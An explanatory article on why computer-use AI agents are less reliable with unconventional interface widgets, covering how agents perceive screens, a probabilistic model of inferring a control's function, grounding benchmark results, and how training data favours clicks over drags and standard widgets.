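# Why computer-use agents are less reliable on unconventional interface widgets

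## What does a computer-use agent see, and what is an unconventional widget?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through its graphical interface, using mouse and keyboard actions. If a user asks it to book a train ticket, for example, the agent clicks, types and scrolls through the booking site much as a person would. OpenAI's Operator, which opened to some paying subscribers in January 2025, was an early commercial example. *UI-TARS* (Qin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) recounts that older automation software matched instructions to predefined rules and called other programs through their APIs, and a person had to step in whenever the workflow changed. An agent that works through the screen needs no special connection to each program, so in principle it can use any software that a person can use by hand.

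A computer-use agent usually has no manual for the program it is using. It has to infer, largely from appearance, what each widget (a control such as a button, slider or date picker) does. Most software follows common design conventions, so the inference is usually right. The agent is more likely to go wrong with a switch that doesn't look like a switch, or a button that ignores an ordinary click. There is little direct evidence about such controls. Most published experiments test familiar widgets, familiar widgets in altered styles, or rarely used actions, and their results may not apply to a widget that is new in both look and behaviour.

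### The loop of screenshot, reasoning and action

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the announcement of the model behind Operator, describes the agent's work as a cycle of perception, reasoning and action that continues until the task ends. For example, the instruction might be to turn on emailed receipts in an online account.

1. The agent's software takes a screenshot and adds it to the model's context, the material from which the model works. The instruction is already there, along with earlier screenshots and actions.
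2. The model reasons in words about what to do next. Here it notes an empty checkbox labelled "Email me receipts" and a Save button below it.
3. The model outputs an action, such as a click 412 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 305 from the top.
4. A virtual mouse performs the click, the page responds, and a new screenshot shows a tick in the box.
5. The model reasons again and clicks Save. This last click is the commit, the step that makes a change take effect. The loop stops when the model judges the task complete or needs something from the user.

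Like OpenAI's system, the openly available agent UI-TARS, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, writes out its reasoning as a "thought" before each action.

In this loop, the agent has two chances to learn what a control does, from its appearance before the action and from what has changed in the next screenshot. Screenshots are still images, so the agent can miss an animation or a brief message that appears between them. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the research group XLANG Lab, treats screens that change between observation and action as a separate challenge. The agent is also limited by the actions available to it. If it can send only a momentary click, it can't hold a button down, however well it reasons.

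### Pixels, numbered marks and the accessibility tree

The model's input need not be a bare screenshot. Three forms are common, and the receipts checkbox comes out differently in each.

| Form of input | What the model receives | What the model sends back |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-only control | The screenshot alone | Click at (412, 305) |
| Set-of-marks | The screenshot with a numbered label on each element that a user can operate; the checkbox carries the number 7 | Click 7 |
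| Accessibility tree | A text list of the screen's elements, including the line: 23, checkbox, "Email me receipts", not checked | Click 23 |

With only pixels, the model must decide which parts of the screen are controls and then find the exact place its intended action refers to, a step called grounding. Set-of-marks removes most of this work because every numbered element is operable, but the number doesn't show what the element does. The accessibility tree, which exists for assistive software such as screen readers, adds each element's role, name and current state in words, where the program's developers supplied them. Many agents get both a screenshot and the tree.

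The choice of input has large effects. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the same widget tasks with all three forms of input, and one model's success rate differed by 34 percentage points between the accessibility tree and pixels alone. Developers still have reasons to build agents on pixels. Qin and colleagues argue that text descriptions of a screen vary from platform to platform, run long, and often require system permissions that an agent may not have. Operator's model also worked from raw pixels, so companies do ship agents of the kind that depends most on a widget's appearance.

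### Affordances, signifiers and conventions

Design theory has separate words for what a control does and what it appears to do. The first is *affordance*, a term from the psychologist J. J. Gibson. Gao (2026), in *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces*, summarises Gibson's idea as possibilities for action in relation to an actor's capabilities. A staircase affords climbing to an adult but not to a baby. In software, a control's affordance is what it lets the user do, whatever it looks like. This also depends on the user's capabilities, so a button that responds only to a long press affords nothing to an agent whose only mouse action is a quick click.

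The second word is *signifier*, the design theorist Donald Norman's term for a perceptible cue, such as a label, a shape or a shadow, that indicates what a control lets the user do. Gao uses the term to point out that a cue can be strong for a person but weak or absent for an agent, because the agent may receive a text list that omits colour and shadow.

On a screen, a widget can easily look like one thing and do another, because a programmer can attach any behaviour to any picture. The shape of a real door handle partly determines what a hand can do with it, but only the program's code determines what happens when someone clicks a drawn rectangle with a shadow. The rectangle looks like a button only because designers have drawn buttons that way for decades.

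This is also how people manage with software they have never seen. Someone who opens a hotel's booking page for the first time sees a field with a small calendar icon. She expects a click to bring up a grid of days, with arrows at the top to change the month and unavailable days greyed out, because she recognises the kind of widget and has used others like it. If the page does something else, she will notice and adjust. Gao lists learned conventions, along with text, spatial organisation and visual hierarchy, among the things a person uses to interpret a rendered screen.

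Some of these conventions are written down. The World Wide Web Consortium publishes a guide to common widget patterns and their expected behaviour, and component libraries such as Ant Design and MUI provide similar patterns as code. Guan and colleagues combined that guide with the inventories of six libraries into a list of 97 widget types. Such a list is a workable standard for the web, where a date picker is conventional if it looks and behaves like those in the libraries. The standard applies only to the web, because the same widget can be conventional on one device and odd on another. A long press, for example, is routine on a phone but rare with a mouse.

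### Three ways to depart from convention

An unconventional widget is a control that departs from common design practice in how it looks, how it behaves, or how its look and behaviour are paired. An agent needs different things to cope with each kind of departure.

A checkbox redrawn as a small light bulb, dark when off and yellow when on, looks unfamiliar but works like any other checkbox, since one click switches it on and another switches it off. The only difficulty for an agent is recognizing what it sees, because it might mistake the bulb for decoration and never click it, or misread which state means "on". If it does click, the next screenshot shows what the click did.

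A widget can also look familiar but behave unusually, such as a "Delete account" button that works only if the user holds it down for two seconds. The agent recognises the button, places the pointer on it, clicks, and gets a new screenshot in which nothing has changed. It identified the button correctly but wrongly assumed that a click would activate it. To recover, it has to infer from the unchanged screen that the button works differently, though a slow page or a missed click could explain the result just as easily. A label reading "Hold to delete" would help a great deal, because words are signifiers too, so any experiment with such a button has to state whether the label was there.

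A control can be unusual in both how it looks and how it works. A music program might have a dial drawn as a wobbly circle with a few ink strokes around it, which the user sets by dragging along the rim. An agent can't be sure from the picture that this is a control, and even if it suspects so, it doesn't know whether to click it, drag it up and down, drag it around, or scroll over it. Recognition won't help much because the dial doesn't belong to a familiar type, so the agent has to experiment by trying an action, looking for a change, and guessing the rule.

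Real widgets do not always fit neatly into one category. A light bulb in a column of ordinary checkboxes takes some of its meaning from them, and numbers around a hand-drawn dial make it look more like an oven knob. The distinction depends on whether the missing information is in the picture or in the behaviour.

All of these differ from a conventional widget that is merely hard to operate. A thin slider is the typical example. It looks and behaves in the standard way, and an agent may know that it should drag the handle to 37, but it still has to land the pointer on a handle a few pixels wide and release it at exactly the right spot. Missing that spot is a failure of precision, not evidence that agents depend on familiar design. There is a real risk of confusing the two, because Guan and colleagues found ordinary sliders among the widgets on which current agents do worst.

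One way to tell the cases apart is to explain the widget to the agent. If an agent that was failing succeeds once it is told, for example, to "hold this button for two seconds", it lacked an interpretation of the widget. If it still fails after a full explanation, either it executes the action badly or it doesn't have the action it needs. OpenAI's trials of January 2025 include a rough version of this comparison. The model searched a venue-hire site for a concert hall and succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts when the prompt told it to check the filters section, and in 3 of 10 without that hint. The two prompts also differed in how precisely they gave the booking hours, and ten attempts is a small number, so the comparison suggests that hints about an interface help but doesn't show by how much.

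### How capable agents are now

*OSWorld 2.0* is currently the most demanding broad test of computer-use agents. It consists of 108 workflows on desktop applications and self-hosted websites, such as filing an expense claim from a pile of receipts, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes two ways to score it. Full completion counts only the tasks on which an agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints it passes per task. The two can differ widely. An agent that missed exactly one of 27 equal checkpoints in every task would have a partial score of 96% and a full-completion rate of zero.

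The June 2026 paper reported 20.6% full completion for its best agent, Claude Opus 4.8. Later results, which Steel.dev collects in a public table, are higher, but few come from tests run under identical conditions.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Who ran it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's authors, official settings |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
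| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, on its own model |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, on its own model, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | no figure | 72.6% | OpenAI, on its own model, offline tasks only |

The 72.6% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is not comparable to the 20.6% because it is a partial score on the subset of tasks that work without internet access. OpenAI lists Claude Opus 5 at 70.2% on the same subset and measure, but Opus 5 fully completes fewer than a third of the tasks in the whole set. The table does not include two models from November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026) and GPT-6.2 Astra (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

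These low completion rates are weak evidence about widgets. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes most failures to agents losing track of constraints, missing information that arrives mid-task, and skipping verification, and explicitly not to basic control of the interface. Claude Opus 4.8 reaches 83.5% on the benchmark's shorter predecessor. Grounding, the ability to find a described element on the screen, has improved even faster. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests this ability, UI-TARS scored 38.1% in January 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scores 92.7%. Current agents are evidently good with ordinary controls, but none of these scores separates ordinary controls from unconventional ones, so they could hide a weakness confined to unconventional controls.

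OpenAI described a similar weakness in its January 2025 announcement, which included a short table of known strengths and weaknesses. One row covered unfamiliar interfaces and text editing. The model had to enter and format a short text in an online HTML editor, and it succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts. OpenAI wrote that the model "struggles to figure out how to use the provided UI appropriately" when it has rarely seen an interface in training, and that it goes through much trial and error.

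This is weak evidence. The same row also lists imprecise text editing as a cause, so the failures may have had little to do with the interface, and the model is nearly two years old. The statement is also about exposure in training, which is different from convention. A conventional HTML editor can be rare in a model's training data, while a peculiar widget may be common there because it appears on a very popular website. Most of the time, though, conventional widgets are probably the more common ones in training data, since designers reuse them widely and build odd ones once. OpenAI did not make the obvious comparison of trying the same editing task in a familiar editor.

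## How does a model work out what a control does from its appearance?

A pixel-only agent uses a vision-language model, a neural network that accepts images as well as text. The model's only sources of information about a control are the pixels, the instruction, the task history and what it learned in training.

### From pixels to coordinates

The details differ between models, but the work on one screenshot goes roughly like this.

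1. An image encoder cuts the screenshot into small square patches. If each patch were 30 pixels wide, a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels would give 64 columns and 36 rows, or 2,304 patches.
2. The encoder turns the patches into tokens, lists of numbers that the rest of the network can process. It also mixes information between patches, so a token for the edge of a checkbox can carry something about the label beside it.
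3. The network combines these image tokens with tokens for the instruction and for earlier steps of the task.
4. It writes its output one token at a time: the thought, if the agent uses one, then the type of action, then the digits of the coordinates.

Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, put the whole process into one formula, which in words is:

thought, action = model(instruction, screenshots so far, earlier thoughts, earlier actions)

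No term in the formula represents what a control does. Ordinary supervised training doesn't require the model to learn this either, because it rewards the model for predicting the next token of the correct action. A model might learn to associate the word "submit" with a coloured rectangle at the bottom of a form, and click in the right place, without representing that the rectangle sends the form.

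Grounding tests have the same gap. *GoClick* (2026), which describes a small grounding model, defines the task as mapping a screenshot and a phrase to coordinates or a box. The phrase can describe the target by its place ("the button at the top right"), its appearance ("the blue submit button"), its function ("the login field") or a mixture of these. Only a phrase about function requires the model to connect what the screenshot shows with what the control is for, and benchmarks usually count an answer as correct if the point lands inside the target's box, regardless of how the model chose it.

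An agent's written thought may well state a control's function, such as "this dial sets the threshold". This is useful evidence about the agent, but its click doesn't always follow from the thought. Wang and colleagues found cases in which a model named the correct element in its reasoning and then gave unrelated coordinates.

The patches also limit how much detail the model receives. In the grounding benchmark *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), the average target covers 0.07% of the screen. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, that would be a square about 38 pixels wide, covering only the area of one or two of the patches above. Models often limit image size too, so a larger screenshot has to be shrunk first. A small notch or pointer that distinguishes one control from another may be barely visible in the image the network processes.

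### The cues and how they conflict

A screenshot usually offers several cues to what a control does, and each can mislead.

| Cue | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text | A rectangle reading "Save" saves the file | The words may be a heading, or the label of the field next to them |
| Icon | A magnifying glass opens a search | In an image editor, the same icon zooms in |
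| Shape and colour | A long white box accepts typing | Boxes with different purposes look alike |
| Position | A cross in the top corner closes the window | It may close only one panel |
| Neighbours | A button beside "Delete" probably also acts on files | Designers sometimes put unrelated controls together |
| Instruction | "Turn up the volume" implies that something on the screen controls volume | The screen may have no such control |

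Printed text is often the strongest cue, since the model can match it to words in the instruction, but models can rely on it too much. When told to fill in a first name, some of the models that Wang and colleagues examined clicked the words "First Name" instead of the input field below them. Shape causes similar mistakes. In the same study, a spreadsheet's formula bar was mistaken for a browser's search bar because both are white rectangles near the top of the screen.

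Li and colleagues tested whether reasoning about a target's neighbours helps a model find it. In their search system, GPT-4o suggests where the target might be, and a smaller model, OS-Atlas-7B, finds the exact spot. GPT-4o also names elements likely to be nearby, on the reasoning that a "new" button usually sits close to a "delete" button. The system found 48.1% of targets with this step and 46.4% without it. The difference is small, but the neighbouring elements were visible in the screenshot either way, so the experiment measures only the benefit of reasoning about them explicitly.

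Unlike the other cues, the instruction comes from outside the screen, and it normally assumes that the target exists. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, OSWorld-G, that includes 54 impossible requests, such as opening Firefox on a screen that doesn't show it. OpenAI's Operator and the largest version of UI-TARS correctly refused none of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 38.9%, and the researchers' own models, which had refusals in their training data, refused 7.4%. These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may refuse more often. The results still show that an instruction can lead a model to choose a control when nothing on the screen fits.

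### A probability model of the inference

Bayes' rule gives a convenient way to think about how these cues combine:

P(function | look, instruction) ∝ P(look | function) × P(instruction | function) × P(function)

The left side is the probability that a control has a certain function, given how it looks and what the user asked for. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one computes the right side for each candidate function, then divides each result by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. P(look | function) is how often controls with that function look like this one. P(instruction | function) is how likely a user would be to give this instruction if the control had that function. P(function) is the base rate, or how common the function is among all controls.

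This is an explanatory model. Nobody has found this calculation inside a network, and a network could produce the same clicks by associating pictures and words directly with places on the screen.

Suppose an agent is told to "set the threshold to 70" and sees a grey disc with a small notch. The disc could be a dial, a status light that does nothing when clicked, or a radio button (a round button in a set where only one can be on at a time).

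| | Radio button | Status light | Dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Probability of this look | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Probability of this instruction | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Product of the three | 0.00900 | 0.00035 | 0.00090 |
| Resulting probability | 88% | 3% | 9% |

The disc is a dial, but an agent that picks the most probable function will treat it as a radio button and click it. In this example, radio buttons are 12 times as common as dials and 15 times as likely to look like a notched grey disc, which together favour the radio button by 180 to 1. The instruction favours the dial by 18 to 1, so the radio button is still 10 times as probable.

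Now suppose the designer prints a scale from 0 to 100 around the disc. Let the probability of such a scale be 0.01 for a radio button, 0.02 for a status light and 0.80 for a dial. Multiplying in these probabilities raises the dial to about 88% and leaves the radio button with about 11%. The control works as it did before and the disc looks the same, but adding one conventional signifier changes the most likely answer from radio button to dial. This change also depends on the instruction, because with the scale alone the dial would reach only 24%.

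The agent can also learn from a failed click. Suppose it clicks the unmarked disc and nothing changes. A radio button would stay the same only if it was already on, so we can assign no change a probability of 0.05 for a radio button and 0.95 for the other two. The probability that the disc is a dial then rises from 9% to about 52%. In this example, one failed click makes the dial the best guess, provided the agent treats the unchanged screen as evidence and doesn't simply click again.

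The formula helps distinguish three kinds of unconventional widget. An unusual look makes P(look | function) small for the true function, as with the disc. A rare function has a low base rate, which a model would have to learn from its training data. When a familiar-looking widget behaves unusually, as with a delete button that the user must hold down, every term strongly favours the wrong answer, and the agent can't discover the problem until it acts.

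The model makes two simplifications. It multiplies the terms as if the cues were independent once the function is known, but designers choose a control's shape and scale together, so the calculation may count the same evidence twice. It also considers only three functions and gives any other function zero probability, whereas a real vision-language model can at least describe an object it has no name for.

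### Are controls harder to find without a printed label?

If models rely on printed text, they should do worse on controls that have none. Li and colleagues divided the 1,581 targets of ScreenSpot-Pro into text and icons, and counted a target as an icon only if it had no text hint, so an icon with a caption counts as text. OSWorld-G divides its targets similarly but more loosely into text matching, where the instruction contains words printed on the screen, and element recognition, which covers icons, images and buttons. The table shows the percentage of targets that each model located, as reported by Xie and colleagues.

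| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro, text | ScreenSpot-Pro, icons | OSWorld-G, text matching | OSWorld-G, element recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | 28.1 | 4.0 | 44.1 | 29.4 |
| Operator | 45.0 | 23.0 | 51.3 | 42.4 |
| UI-TARS-72B | 50.9 | 17.5 | 69.4 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 63.2 | 22.5 | 63.2 | 47.3 |
| Jedi-7B | 52.6 | 18.2 | 65.9 | 55.5 |

Every model did better on text than on icons, and on ScreenSpot-Pro the gaps range from 22 to 41 percentage points. These results date from May 2025, and the gap must be smaller for the best models now. GPT-6 Astra scores 92.7% overall. Because text makes up 62.6% of the targets, it must have located at least 80% of the icons even if it found every text target, so its gap is at most about 20 points.

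The older gap is consistent with models relying on labels, but it could have other explanations. The text and icon targets are different controls, and the mix of the two varies by program. In the statistics package Stata, 41 of 49 targets are icons, compared with 14 of 77 in the design program SolidWorks. Differences between programs can't fully explain the gap, though, because Qwen2.5-VL-32B had a large gap in all six categories of software. In office programs, for example, it located 76.3% of text targets and 37.7% of icons.

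Some of the difficulty is seeing small things. *PreView* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, went from 43.1% to 56.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro when it received cropped and enlarged views of relevant areas, without any labels or explanations of the controls. Li and colleagues let OS-Atlas-7B make a first guess, cropped the screenshot around that guess, and asked again. Its accuracy rose from 28.1% to 55.7% on text and from 4.0% to 15.1% on icons, so the gap between them widened from 24 points to 41. This suggests that small size wasn't the only problem with the icons, although a first guess in the wrong part of the screen would also have led to a useless crop.

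The much narrower gaps on OSWorld-G are harder to interpret. UI-TARS-72B has a gap of 33 points on ScreenSpot-Pro but only 9 on OSWorld-G, which uses screenshots of ordinary size from more common software. However, OSWorld-G's 564 examples have 1,065 category entries, so some examples probably count towards both columns. A button with words on it, for instance, can be an example of element recognition. This overlap would shrink the gap even if unlabelled controls were as hard as they are on ScreenSpot-Pro.

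Success on text targets also doesn't show that a model understands them. If the instruction is "select 'As Attachment'" and those words are on the screen, the model can match them without knowing what an attachment is. An icon without a label can still be conventional. The floppy disk for "save", for example, is one of the oldest conventions in software. The gap is between labelled and unlabelled controls, and most of both are familiar to people who use the programs. A better comparison would show the same control with and without its label, and ask for it by function both times.

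### How much is knowledge of the interface?

Xie and colleagues came closer to such a comparison with OSWorld-G. They rewrote every instruction so that someone with almost no experience of software could follow it, but kept the screenshot and the target the same. "Open the filter function for search settings" became an instruction to click the button with a funnel icon to the right of the "search settings" bar. Following the original instruction required recognizing that a funnel means "filter".

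Most models did better with the rewritten instructions. The researchers' Jedi model had trailed the largest UI-TARS model on the original wording, but roughly matched it on the new wording. The researchers conclude that smaller models can already locate a described object well enough, and that the larger model's remaining advantage may be background knowledge. This is the best evidence here that knowledge of what icons and components mean contributes separately to performance. However, the new instruction about the funnel also gives the button's location, so part of the improvement may come from the extra directions.

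Other results suggest that models know quite a lot about ordinary controls. On UI-Vision, a test on desktop software, Xie and colleagues report that UI-TARS-72B located almost as many targets from descriptions of function (30.5%) as from basic descriptions (31.4%), but only 14.7% from spatial descriptions. *GUI Knowledge Bench* (2025), which tests vision-language models' knowledge of interfaces directly, also found that they generally know what individual widgets do. They were weaker at keeping track of a system's state, following conventions of interaction and judging whether a task was complete.

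That is roughly what we would expect if models had learned many familiar controls. A model can know that a funnel icon means filter and a gear icon opens settings without being able to work out what a new symbol does. None of these tests used controls invented for testing, so they show that models know existing conventions, but not how well models could do without them.

### What studies inside the network have tested

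A model's clicks alone can't show whether it inferred a control's function or took a shortcut. The network's internal activity can offer more direct evidence, but most published work on interface models addresses other questions. *V2P* (2026) presents a grounding model with maps of its attention, which show the parts of the image that most influence its answer. In several successful cases, the maps closely follow the outlines of buttons, text fields and icons. This shows that the model separated the right object from its background, but not what function it inferred for that object. Because these cases were selected from the model's successes, they also can't show how often its attention is right.

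*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) examines a web agent in much more depth, though the agent works entirely from text. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to choose from a list of the actions available on a live web page. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, it chose something that wasn't on the list. It often tried to use a "Search" or "Find" element that the page didn't have. For example, when asked to find a particular car on a dealer's site, it tried to type into an unlisted search field instead of clicking a link called "Shop".

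The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity, to predict these mistakes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, the probe scored 0.80 before the model had written any of its answer, so the tendency to invent an element was already present when the model began to write. Pushing the internal activity along the direction the probe had found corrected 85% of the mistakes but also spoiled 7% of the valid actions. In terms of the probability model, these mistakes look like a strong expectation about websites overriding the evidence of the list, though the study didn't test that interpretation.

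It also didn't test whether a model can infer a control's function from its appearance, because its model never saw a screen and the list already described what the model could do. A short literature search found no study of a model's internals that tests this. Such a study might show a vision-language model controls that look unfamiliar and check whether its internal activity distinguishes a dial from a radio button. It would then have to alter that activity and see whether the agent drags instead of clicking. A positive result would need repeating under different conditions, since the direction that Aghzal and colleagues found lost much of its effect after a minor change in how the prompt listed the actions.

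Experiments that vary the model's input have come no closer to isolating how it infers a control's function. *ScreenHaystack* (2026) varies the position of a simple target, such as a red star or a red circle reading "OK", on a screenshot to find out where models overlook it. Wang and colleagues say that grounding requires a model to recognise an element's appearance, understand its affordance and reason about its place among other elements. Their benchmark varies appearance and spatial relations separately, but it has no separate test of affordance.

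## What does training teach a model about widgets, and what does it leave out?

Developers turn a general vision-language model into a computer-use agent by training it further on interface data. Some of this is grounding data, which pairs a description of an element with its location in a screenshot. Much of the rest is action traces, which record whole tasks with the screen and the action at every step. Grounding data is much easier to produce, because a program can generate it without anyone carrying out a task. As a result, most of the widgets in the training data appear only in labelled screenshots, with no record of anyone using them.

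### From web page to training example

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use*, describe one such process in detail.

1. They start from 2.6 billion addresses in CommonCrawl, a public archive of the web, and keep at most 50 pages from each site, because pages on one site tend to share a layout.
2. A browser opens each page in a window of random size and takes a screenshot. A set of rules picks out the elements in the page's code that are probably interactive, and the browser reports the box that each one occupies.
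3. Filters remove broken and very simple pages, which leaves 73.5 million.
4. GPT-4o writes captions for ten elements per screenshot. Another OpenAI model, o3, uses the captions and coordinates to write instructions together with the correct actions.

This process favours standard widgets. A control that exists on only one site can appear in at most 50 of the 73.5 million pages, while an ordinary dropdown could appear in millions. The rules in step 2 also depend on how the programmer built the control. If a dial is a drawing inside an HTML canvas, the page's code contains one rectangle for the whole canvas and no separate entry for the dial.

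The process also never checks what a control does. The researchers told o3 to make the combinations of actions as diverse as possible, and explicitly allowed it to write a drag for a button that can't be dragged. Such an example can teach a model to turn an instruction into two points on the screen, but not which controls respond to dragging.

### How UI-TARS learned about controls

UI-TARS had richer training, on about 50 billion tokens. Qin and colleagues collected screenshots of websites, apps and operating systems, and used parsing tools to record each element's type, bounding box and text. They used this data to create several kinds of training tasks.

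In one exercise, UI-TARS lists the visible elements and describes each one's type, appearance, position and function. It might describe the earlier example as a checkbox, shown as a small empty square to the left of "Email me receipts", that turns on when clicked. Another vision-language model wrote the training descriptions from the recorded data and the image. The stated function is therefore that model's interpretation, which will usually be right for a checkbox. But that model would probably describe a delete button that the user must hold down as an ordinary button, and UI-TARS would learn the mistake.

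In UI-TARS's grounding exercises, the correct answer is the centre of the element's box. *SecAgent* (2026), which describes a phone agent, uses the same rule and turns each grounding example into a task that consists of one click. Clicking the centre makes sense for a button, but on many sliders it sets the middle value, whatever value the user wanted.

A third exercise comes closer to teaching the model what controls do. UI-TARS receives two consecutive screenshots, describes what changed, and decides whether an action such as a click took place. Some pairs show only an animation or a page refresh, so the model has to tell these apart from the effects of an action. The exercise trains the model to infer an action from its effect, but an agent facing a new control needs to predict the effect of an action it hasn't taken yet.

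Xie, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *T2T Technical Report*, converted tutorial videos into training examples, including 785,483 in which the model has to predict how the screen will change after a given action. They didn't train their own model, T2T-8B, on these examples, so their results don't show whether practicing such predictions helps.

UI-TARS also learned from action traces, some from people the developers asked to carry out tasks on PCs and others from public datasets. The public data contained 18.4 million elements for grounding but only about 151,000 traces, of which 145,000 were from phones, 6,400 from the web and none from desktop programs. Each action had to come from a fixed list. On a desktop, UI-TARS can click, double-click, right-click, scroll, type, press a keyboard shortcut, or drag from one point to another. It can long-press only on phones, and no single action follows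 a curve. UI-TARS therefore couldn't operate that delete button on a desktop, or follow the rim of a dial in one continuous movement.

People who record demonstrations usually avoid mistakes, so the traces contain few examples of what to do when a click has no effect. Qin and colleagues noticed that agents could get stuck clicking an unresponsive button. They ran UI-TARS on hundreds of virtual computers, asked annotators to find its errors, and trained it on both a corrected action and a way to recover. For example, if it had closed a page instead of bookmarking it, the recovery was to reopen the page and try again. But their automatic filters discarded traces with redundant actions that changed nothing on the screen. This probably removed some useless repetition, along with some of the trial and error that an unfamiliar control requires.

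### Why clicks dominate the data

Clicks make up most of the recorded actions in several datasets. *HiconAgent* (2025) reports that 64.1% of actions in AMEX, a collection of Android phone tasks that UI-TARS also used, are clicks and 19.7% are scrolls. In the test portion of GUI-Odyssey, another of UI-TARS's sources, 0.36% of actions are long presses. The steps in the tutorial videos that Xie, Fei and colleagues converted are more varied, but 59.5% are still clicks and 7.8% are drags.

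People click more than they drag, so some of this imbalance is realistic. Grounding data adds to it, because an element's bounding box gives a place to click, whereas a drag also needs a destination and a reason for moving something there. *DragOn* (Bout, Langevin and Riochet, 2026) compares the largest collections. One click dataset covers 13 million elements, while two earlier drag datasets contain 161,000 and 20,000 examples. Most benchmarks have also favoured single clicks, so a developer whose model scores well on them has little reason to collect drag data.

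### A test with dragging and drawing

To find out where agents fail, Zhang and colleagues first gave GPT-5.4, OpenAI's March 2026 model, nearly 200 tasks in office work, web use and games on a Windows virtual machine. They examined every failure that the machine or its tools hadn't caused. In office work, the largest source of error was trouble carrying out an action at the right place on the screen. Complex interactions, such as drags, failed far more often than simple clicks.

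They then built a benchmark, CUActSpot, from 206 hand-made samples. Each has a screenshot and an instruction that calls for one point (a click), two points (a drag) or several (a drawing). The samples cover five kinds of target and 33 detailed types of task. Three people who hadn't written the samples attempted them, and the researchers removed any that people couldn't complete. They also tried to avoid questions that require knowledge of a particular program.

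To score answers, the researchers marked correct regions on each screenshot and banned regions on some. Suppose the task is to copy a formula by dragging the corner of cell I7 down to the corner of cell I13. The model must place its first point in the region around I7's corner and its second in the region around I13's. If the task is to select a sentence, the model may start at either end. Any point in a banned region makes the answer wrong, so a model can't succeed by scattering points over the screen.

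The table shows the percentage of samples that each of three models got right. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Instruct is an openly available interface model, and Phi-Ground-Any-4B is a small model that Zhang and colleagues trained.

| Test | Example task | GUI-Owl | Phi-Ground-Any | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUActSpot, standard widgets | Drag a video's progress bar to 10:15 | 23.7 | 44.7 | 73.7 |
| CUActSpot, text | Put the cursor before a given phrase | 15.6 | 34.4 | 43.8 |
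| CUActSpot, tables | Drag a cell's corner to copy a formula | 18.8 | 68.8 | 87.5 |
| CUActSpot, canvas | Connect an arrow to a box in a diagram | 9.4 | 40.6 | 65.6 |
| CUActSpot, natural images | Trace the outline of a reflection | 9.5 | 33.3 | 47.6 |
| CUActSpot, average | | 15.4 | 44.4 | 63.6 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Click a small icon in professional software | 71.1 | 26.3 | 44.5 |

GUI-Owl beats GPT-5.4 by 27 points on ScreenSpot-Pro but trails it by 48 on CUActSpot, so skill at clicking small targets evidently doesn't guarantee skill at other actions. Part of GUI-Owl's low score may come from the form of its answers, because a model that has learned to return only one location on the screen will fail a drag even if it understands the task. Knowing specific programs also helps a model on ScreenSpot-Pro, for example knowing what the icon for Photoshop's dodge tool looks like.

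CUActSpot's five categories are also small. Judging from the scores, the standard-widget category has about 38 samples, so one more correct answer adds 2.6 points. A sample of that size is enough to establish a 50-point difference between GUI-Owl and GPT-5.4 on widgets, but not to rank models a few points apart.

Zhang and colleagues tested the contrast on OSWorld, the predecessor of *OSWorld 2.0*, in which agents carry out whole tasks. GPT-5.4 planned each step and wrote an instruction for it, and either a second model or GPT-5.4 itself chose the coordinates. The agents completed 37.7% of tasks when GUI-Owl chose the coordinates, 42.4% when Phi-Ground-Any did and 44.1% when GPT-5.4 did. GUI-Owl, the model with the best ScreenSpot-Pro score, produced the worst result of the three, although the differences are only a few points. Bout and colleagues count 50 of 361 OSWorld tasks (13.9%) that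 require at least one drag, so better dragging could account for a gap of this size, but the overall scores don't show whether it did.

### What more varied training data changed

Zhang and colleagues generated about 50 million examples to train Phi-Ground-Any. For everything except widgets and photographs, they built or adapted the scenes with code, so they knew the exact position of every letter, cell and shape. Those positions let o3 invent fairly complicated tasks. For instance, given an arrow and an ellipse, it could calculate where to drag the arrow so its tip would touch the top of the ellipse.

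To test the value of varied data, they trained on widget data first, then added one other kind at a time. The last, OpenCUA, consists of actions that people recorded.

| Training data | Widgets | Text | Tables | Canvas | Images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million widget examples | 31.6 | 6.3 | 21.9 | 9.4 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Plus 1 million text | 34.2 | 31.3 | 28.1 | 9.4 | 4.8 | 21.5 |
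| Plus 1 million tables | 23.7 | 28.1 | 40.6 | 10.9 | 9.5 | 22.5 |
| Plus 1 million canvas | 28.9 | 25.0 | 46.9 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 28.5 |
| Plus 1 million images | 26.3 | 28.1 | 50.0 | 29.7 | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Plus 0.5 million OpenCUA | 34.2 | 31.3 | 56.3 | 37.5 | 26.2 | 37.1 |

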